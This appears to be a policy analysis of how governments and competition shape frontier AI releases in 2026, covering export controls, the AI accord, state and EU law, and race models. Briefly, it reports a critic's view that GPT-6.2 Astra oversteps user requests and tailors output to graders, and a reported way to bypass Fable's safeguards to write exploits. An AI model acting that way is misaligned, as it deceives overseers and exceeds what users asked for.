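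xAI writes in its framework that large-scale distillation of reasoning is highly effective at reproducing advanced abilities with far less computing power. It cites DeepSeek's report on R1. In that report, however, DeepSeek trained small models on the output of its own large one, with full access to the reasoning. A company that copies a competitor has to work through the public interface, where Anthropic, for example, hides reasoning and cuts off suspected collectors. Interconnects thinks distillation helps open models on benchmarks to some extent but perhaps not substantially. The truth probably depends on how well the defences work, and the developers who publish figures on that have an interest in them.

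Distillation can copy only what the public model will answer, which limits how well it transfers dangerous skills. Fable 5.2 routes requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, so someone who distils Fable gets its programming skill but, on exploits, at most what the older model will answer. This routing protects Fable's hacking ability from copying as well as from misuse, although general programming skill may give the copy much of that ability.

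Rivals can copy little from a withheld model. But if a developer with a looser policy released the strongest model with few blocks, rivals could start training on its answers the same day, and the developer's lead would begin to shrink.

#### Hiring

Researchers take methods with them when they change employers. Meta rebuilt its AI division in 2025 partly by recruiting from OpenAI and other competitors. In 2023 it had lost researchers to the new company Mistral, whose Mixtral model came out that December and, according to Cloutier and colleagues, built momentum towards GPT-4's level. Hiring can also show outsiders what a developer is working on. OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown, a specialist in AI that plans ahead, was one of the signs that it was working on reasoning models. Because methods are easier to move than data centres, hiring helps most when the leader's advantage is a method.

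#### What could widen it

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a better way to train models and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. If they are right, a short lag late in an era is weak evidence of how long the lag will be just after the next breakthrough. The leaders are also releasing models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with one every 120 days in the second.

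The software around a model also contributes to the gap. Interconnects points out that a modern system includes much more than its weights, and that Mythos probably came with innovations in this software. A rival working from published weights would still have to rebuild it. Finally, a developer can use a withheld model to help build its successor. If the model helps a lot, the leader's advantage grows during the months when the public sees no progress.

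### When OpenAI is the looser developer

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic on hacking, both in its written thresholds and in its vetting of everyone who uses GPT-6 Cyber. But it is looser about how quickly it releases models. It put GPT-6 Astra on sale within a month of its first warning, while Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview.

OpenAI may also tolerate more misbehaviour in a model it sells. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to stay within its instructions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the newer model often goes beyond what a user asked for and tailors its output to the graders that score it. He calls it "pretty misaligned" and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This is a critic's reading of early reactions, not the result of a controlled test. But Altman conceded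 at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

How far looser developers are behind the frontier depends a great deal on whether OpenAI counts as one. If looseness is judged by speed of release, OpenAI counts, and it was 1 point behind in October. By November, the gap was so small that the order depended on the models' effort setting. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 still leads the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at 62 one step lower. If OpenAI counts, a looser developer already sells a model that is arguably the strongest in public hands.

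If a looser policy instead means blocking the fewest hacking requests, OpenAI no longer qualifies, because it tightened those blocks for GPT-6.2, and Meta becomes the leading candidate. Meta was 2 points behind on one version of the index and at least 8 behind on the next. If the main concern is a model that nobody can withdraw after release, the relevant developer is Moonshot, which in October was 12 points behind in general ability and possibly much closer in coding.

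## How governments can block or delay a release

A developer with a looser policy can put its best model on sale only if its government lets it. In June 2026 the United States government forced the strongest public model, Claude Fable 5, off the market three days after its release, although no American law required developers to get a licence for an AI model. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the public 13 days after that. Both companies cooperated, and a company determined to sell would test the government's powers much harder.

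### Voluntary review before release

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. The agreements let officials test models from xAI, which has the loosest written policy of the American developers. Officials can learn about a model's risks this way, but testing doesn't give them the power to stop its release.

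On 2 June, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and could choose those partners together with officials.

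The 30 days for review come before partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that a public release typically follows the partner phase, so the public could wait longer. A full 30-day review and a 13-day partner phase, the length of GPT-5.6 Sol's, would take about six weeks in total.

Agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.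 Limiting employees' access may hurt a developer more than the lost sales, because it slows work on the next model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which shortens the interruption but leaves less time to fix whatever the reviewers find.

Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

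Trump's order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck argues that a president can't go further without Congress, because existing national-security laws offer no obvious basis for making a company submit its model. He may well be right about compulsory testing, but ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a way to stop sales without requiring tests.

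### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 12 June, a letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its other models (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

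Lutnick gave no specific reasons in the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find unknown security flaws and write exploits.

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As far as it could tell, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without the technique. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness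 would essentially halt all new releases.

Anthropic had a product to defend, but at least one outsider agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, says in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that "pretty much nobody" in his field saw a factual basis for the order. He had read an analysis of the research, which he attributed to Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer.

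On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For the next few days, approved organisations could use the model without its usual blocks, while the public couldn't use it even with them. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model, rather than about the model itself.

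The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

#### Whether a chat with a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

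The department does this through private "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but considers the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. A rule about spies in a few named countries is an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users in other countries.

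It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

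Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the rules. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. The rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to its source code. This weakens an argument the government could make, that access to Fable is an export because foreign rivals can distil the model from its answers.

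That comparison is weaker than it looks, because reverse engineering a program is slow and often fails, while Anthropic says distillation is already widespread. Even so, the department would have had to defend a new reading of its rules that conflicted with its published opinions.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department can therefore take a model off the market in an evening, while a court may need months to decide whether the order was legal, so the order's speed matters more for a release than its legality.

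### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a small group. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one. All roughly 20 customers were based in the United States, although their employees abroad could use the model, according to The New Indian Express. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

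OpenAI cited no legal duty to wait. It described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the June order's framework, which agencies hadn't yet written. The request came while Fable was still offline, so OpenAI could see what the government could do to a company's flagship model.

OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks. Altman accepted thorough safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," TechCentral reports. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

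Their complaint is about fairness, but published criteria would also let outsiders estimate which models the government would delay. Under the June arrangements, even OpenAI probably didn't know what its next model would have to score to avoid a preview.

### What a developer risks by refusing

A developer can legally ignore the executive order, decline the review and sell its model the next day. It would lose a say in which partners get access first and, as a source puts it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the government's "good graces".

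Developers may benefit from staying on good terms with the government. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the clause ruling out compulsory licences does not cover export controls, and that a model the NSA has designated as covered is a strong candidate for them. An uncooperative developer might therefore get a letter like the one Anthropic received. Cooperating also carries a risk, because it gives officials test results that could justify such a letter.

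Ignoring the letter would be far more serious, because wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry fines of up to $1 million each and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals. A stubborn developer would more likely obey and sue, or build a nationality check. Lutnick's letter restricted access by foreigners, so a company that could reliably identify Americans and permanent residents could have kept selling to them. A developer that built such a check in advance could still release a model inside the United States after receiving the same kind of letter.

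The government also chooses which developers to act against. Just Security mentions speculation that officials singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the theory that officials acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic, but only Anthropic received an order. Anthropic lost Fable in June even though, by its own account, it had put the model's safeguards through thousands of hours of outside and internal attacks. A looser developer on good terms with the White House might face neither a request nor an order.

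### Washington since September

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor to check it again, and has an independent board committee enforce fixes. The committee might delay a release, but that would be the company's own decision. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

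At a meeting on 3 December, the companies since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A signatory that misses these deadlines will face only embarrassment and perhaps informal pressure.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, organized the meeting. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing Trump had released when he launched the task force gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton and the National Cyber Director have since taken charge of a working group on the accord.

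*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It is also building a system for developers to report break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so its creation hasn't given the government a new way to stop a release.

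Another member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel testimony and documents. A deception case is easiest to bring against a company that promised safeguards and didn't deliver them, so it would be harder to bring one against a developer that openly promised very little.

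#### What Congress could add

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. The outline combines independent safety tests with government authority to block models that fail. It also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, though that would slow research more than sales. Representative Greg Casar thinks the outline is too weak and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

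Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. An ordinary AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which he considers within reach. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join.

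Wiblin is more hopeful about narrow measures, such as incident reports and perhaps "kill switches", and about attaching rules to bills that Congress has to pass. A federal power to block releases in 2027 is therefore possible but unlikely, unless an accident changes votes in Congress or the president's mind.

### State laws

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The act does not let the state block or delay a release. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be subject to the act's main requirements.

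A developer also violates the act if it breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to policies that companies otherwise enforce on themselves, but it most constrains the companies with the strictest frameworks. If a company's framework allows it to release any model it considers acceptable, the company can hardly violate it by releasing one.

New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. An earlier draft would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to a power to block releases.

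California may go further by giving the state authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom recommended this on 18 November, along with state safety standards and independent testing from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He has already signed bills that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to verify models, but the shutdown power is still only a proposal. If California enacted it, it would matter well beyond the state, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, but the plan it sent in March has not become law.

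### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation and cooperate with EU authorities since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, under Article 93, request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

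The European Commission has the clearest statutory power to take a general-purpose model off a Western market. The power covers any provider that offers its model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they launch, so a model would normally be available before officials acted. A developer could also skip the EU and release the model elsewhere, including in the US, where the Commission can't block it.

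### Open weights and Chinese developers

A government that wants to stop an open-weight release has to act before publication. The legal case for using American export controls is stronger here than it was with Fable. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, while letting them chat with the model probably isn't. Anyone anywhere can download published weights, so requiring a licence for foreigners to access them would amount to a ban on publication. The developer could still argue that publication is free speech.

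Once a developer has published a model, governments will find it harder to restrict, both legally and in practice. The export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, and no order can recall the copies. The European Commission could make a provider take down its download page in Europe, but existing copies would remain.

The White House chose to leave open models out of its framework, which includes an explicit statement that it doesn't restrict them after release. The government therefore reviews only models that a developer could still switch off, even though nobody can switch off an open model once it is released. The omission matters little while open-weight models are far behind the leaders. If one caught up, an American developer could avoid the review entirely by publishing its model's weights.

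The Chinese developers that publish weights have no reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The United States might instead restrict American companies that host Chinese models. A 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries suits this purpose better than it suited Fable, because it was designed for imports. A legal exemption for "informational materials" would be an obstacle to such a ban. The ban would keep Kimi out of American data centres but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

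Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, and the regulator can keep a service off the Chinese market for as long as it withholds acceptance.

The assessment focuses heavily on content, including political content, so a model could pass it and still be very good at writing exploits. The rules also exempt developers that don't serve the mainland public. As written, they would let Moonshot upload weights to a foreign site without passing the assessment. The Chinese government could surely stop Moonshot by less formal means if it wanted to, so its attitude matters more than the text of the 2023 rules.

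| Instrument | Can it prevent a public release? | For how long? | Whom does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days, plus the partner phase | Developers of leading closed models that volunteer |
| Informal request from the White House | Only if the developer agrees | 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol | Companies that want the government's goodwill |
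| US export-control letter | Yes, unless the developer can sell to Americans alone | No fixed limit; 19 days for Fable 5 | Companies under US jurisdiction; weakest against weights already published |
| White House accord | No | – | Six signatories |
| FTC investigation | No, but it can lead to penalties later | – | Companies doing business in the US |
| California and New York laws | No; they require disclosure | – | Large frontier developers; New York's from January 2027 |
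| California's proposed shutdown power | Yes, in an emergency, if enacted | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU AI Act | Within the EU, usually after launch | No fixed limit | Any provider offering a model there |
| Chinese filing rules | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Until the regulator accepts the filing | Services for the mainland public, not weights published abroad |

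## Why competition may push a developer to release or to hold back

If no government steps in, a developer decides for itself whether to sell its best model, while watching its rivals. Many people fear that caution then achieves little, because the least cautious developer will release anyway and the rest will follow. Anthropic gave a version of this fear as its reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

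### The argument, premise by premise

The argument assumes that several developers will reach a dangerous level of ability at about the same time. If only one could build such a model, nobody could undercut it. In 2026 the leading group was small, and most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind. That lead is long enough for a developer that needs weeks to build safeguards, as Anthropic did before Fable 5, but not for one that needs years.

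It also assumes that each of these developers can release without permission. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 showed that an American company can lose that freedom in an evening. A developer that uploads weights from China has much less to fear from the US government.

At least one developer also has to want to release its model. People disagree about how dangerous a model is, so the more companies have one, the more likely it is that one of them will consider the danger small. But a developer that has read what Mythos Preview did to web browsers has a reason to be careful with its own equally capable model, and OpenAI was already planning a restricted release of a similar model on the day Anthropic made its announcement.

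The argument also depends on a single release being enough to do the damage, whatever other developers do. That is nearly true of models with open weights. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the damage depends on what the developer blocks and how fast it reacts to abuse. If the leading developer holds back for even a few weeks, defenders can use the time to fix flaws.

Finally, the other developers would have to respond by dropping their own safeguards, because caution would lose them customers and no longer protect anyone. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that they don't. Meta's Muse Wonder topped one company's cybersecurity ranking in October, and Google put Gemini 4 Carbon, another strong hacking model, on sale on 10 November. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter limits on hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic kept blocking exploit writing in Fable. This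 evidence is modest, because a few weeks is a short time to change a release plan, but Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) formally analyses the claim that one willing party is enough. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus. Each honestly estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the person who most overestimates the benefit decides for the whole group. The action therefore happens too often, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

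If *n* developers have a dangerous model and each releases it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If five developers can build the model and each independently has a 0.2 probability of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The public would probably get the model even though each developer, taken alone, would probably hold back. If only two developers can build it, the chance falls to 36%. The 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

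Real developers also differ in how cautious they are. If four of the five would each release with a probability of 5% and the fifth with a probability of 60%, the chance of a release is again 67%. That chance would fall only to 60% if the four careful developers never released, but to 23% if the fifth became as careful as they are. In this example, the least cautious developer has the most influence on the chance of a release, and persuading it to be more careful would reduce that chance far more than extra caution by the others.

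The formula also assumes that developers decide independently, which is its weakest assumption. The table keeps each developer's probability at 0.2 and changes only how their decisions relate to each other.

| How the decisions relate | Five developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently | 67% | 36% |
| Half the time nobody would release; otherwise each does so with probability 0.4 | 46% | 32% |
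| All of them make the same choice | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly one releases, or none does | 100% | 40% |

The second row describes developers that face the same government and hear the same news. There is some sign of this in 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google held back Gemini 4 Argon, and *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news report, said Google volunteered to give the US government access first. One day earlier, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Releases also came close together, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all putting new flagships on sale between 9 and 17 November. Ordinary product competition could explain that just as well as a shared view of the danger.

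The last row is the worrying one because a developer gains most from a release when its rivals are holding back and it alone can offer the strongest public model. If that advantage leads a company to release when it would otherwise have waited, one developer's restraint makes another's release more likely, and the true figure could be higher than the one that assumes developers decide independently.

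Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or defer to what the group as a whole would choose. Competing companies can share some evidence by publishing test results. Deferring to the group is harder because competition law limits what rivals may agree about when to sell their products. The curse also works in reverse. If any one of five agencies could block a release, the most fearful agency would decide, and useful models would stay off the market too often.

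### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied teams that understand the danger but each want to win. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, everyone wants the same thing and some people misjudge it.

In one model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

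Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake the leader it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and could then expect about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that the safest the leader can afford to be is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

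or full safety, if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that having more teams can do so too. They also found that knowing exactly how close a rival is adds to the risk, because a team can then tell how much safety it has to give up. Sharing test results helps prevent honest misjudgement but can increase the danger in a race, which makes disclosure rules hard to design.

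The model's assumptions fit a product launch badly. It assumes one race with one winner, but the top of the index changed hands repeatedly in autumn 2026, and customers could buy from several companies at once. It includes no government or liability, and its customers never punish a reckless team. It also treats safety purely as a delay, although Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to everyone partly because it had built the blocks. The model is more informative about a race to automate AI research, where the advantage of being first might be permanent, than about which company sells the best chatbot in a given month.

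### What the policies say about rivals

#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's competitor clause would let it loosen its own rules after a rival has behaved carelessly. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a short version, in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full passage in the Preparedness Framework is more demanding. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of ability, but only if:

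- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate this.

A rival's carelessly developed hacking model would therefore not let OpenAI relax its biology safeguards. But OpenAI could loosen its safeguards against hacking once the rival had developed the model, even if the rival never released it.

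The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once attackers can buy one unblocked model, a second adds less danger, so OpenAI could argue that matching the rival changes little. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival is a more effective limit. If two companies had this clause, they could not keep loosening their standards in response to each other, because neither could become less strict than the other. Both could still loosen their standards until they were only slightly stricter than a third company that had no such rule.

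OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary release decisions, since its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce specifically that a rival's conduct influenced the group. A careless release elsewhere could therefore lower OpenAI's standard in practice without OpenAI invoking the clause.

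METR, which helped design policies of this kind in 2023, had suggested that a company using an escape clause should have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI has to acknowledge only that it changed its requirements.

#### Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's promises about competitors mostly work in the opposite direction, since they commit it to more caution in certain circumstances:

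- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay as needed until it does.
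- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one past its threshold for automated research. A model that excelled at hacking but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise to delay.

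The promise for when Anthropic is ahead follows the logic of the racing model, in which a leader can take more care the larger its lead. The list omits the case that people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list doesn't cover. If it decides that the industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it visible when Anthropic uses rivals as an excuse, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

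#### Google's position

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google attached no conditions like OpenAI's. According to a ConductAtlas summary, Google thinks its security measures will be fully beneficial only if the industry adopts them broadly.

Google published version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment. A company that decides internally how much risk is acceptable hardly needs a clause about competitors, because it can consider a rival's release whenever it makes that decision. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" gives Meta similar discretion.

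No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes only tighter requirements. The lack of an announcement from Google is weaker evidence that it has not invoked its clause, because Google never promised to announce it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

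Anthropic gave up its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in February 2026, even though no rival had forced it to. Its older policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case, and it found the US government more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.

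Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of protection for a model's weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic said the pledge had worked until then. The company had developed better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse because of it, and in May 2025 switched on its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of requirements it might impose later.

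Critics called this a broken promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had assured them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that a commitment was never real if the company could delete it when it became inconvenient. They also objected to the idea that a cautious developer must keep up with incautious ones, since a company that moves as fast as its reckless rivals is no longer cautious. A few pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company listed its shares.

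Defenders of the change said the policy was not mainly meant to make one company pause. They also thought the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgment, because staff will look hard for reasons to call a model safe if calling it dangerous means stopping work for years. They expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to recruit and raise money.

The critics are right that outsiders had relied on something Anthropic could remove at will. The point about distorted judgment is also a good one, because a company that no longer has to stop can more easily admit that a model is dangerous. But six weeks later, without the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no threshold obliged it to, which is evidence against the fear that only a binding promise would hold it back. Still, keeping one model from the public for nine weeks, while selling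 a competitive Opus, was a much smaller sacrifice than the pause of several years that the old policy might have required.

### What a developer gains and loses by releasing

A developer has already paid for training when it decides whether to release a model, so most of the revenue from a public release is a net gain. A model that only fifty organisations can use earns far less than one on general sale. First place on an index attracts customers who want to try the leading model, and some stay because they have built their software around it. Investors watch the same figures, which mattered to Anthropic as it prepared to list its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a new model every 51 days on average, so a delay also uses up a large part of a model's useful life.

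Little of this money depends on the dangerous abilities. Fable 5.2 scored almost as well as the unblocked Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific work, and most customers never ask for an exploit. Competition therefore gives developers a strong reason to release a model, but a much weaker reason to release it without blocks. False alarms are an exception, because a programmer whose harmless request is blocked may switch to another developer's model. A developer under pressure is more likely to loosen its classifiers a little with each version than to switch them off.

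A developer that is behind can't win customers by having the best general model, so it has more to gain from loose safeguards than the leaders do. It may use them to attract customers the leaders turn away, including honest security researchers who resent the limits on public models.

#### Liability and reputation

A company can't lose more than it is worth, which weakens liability as a restraint on smaller developers. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after two more months of work on safeguards, would add $500 million in profit but also a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, roughly the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the early release would be a net loss for society.

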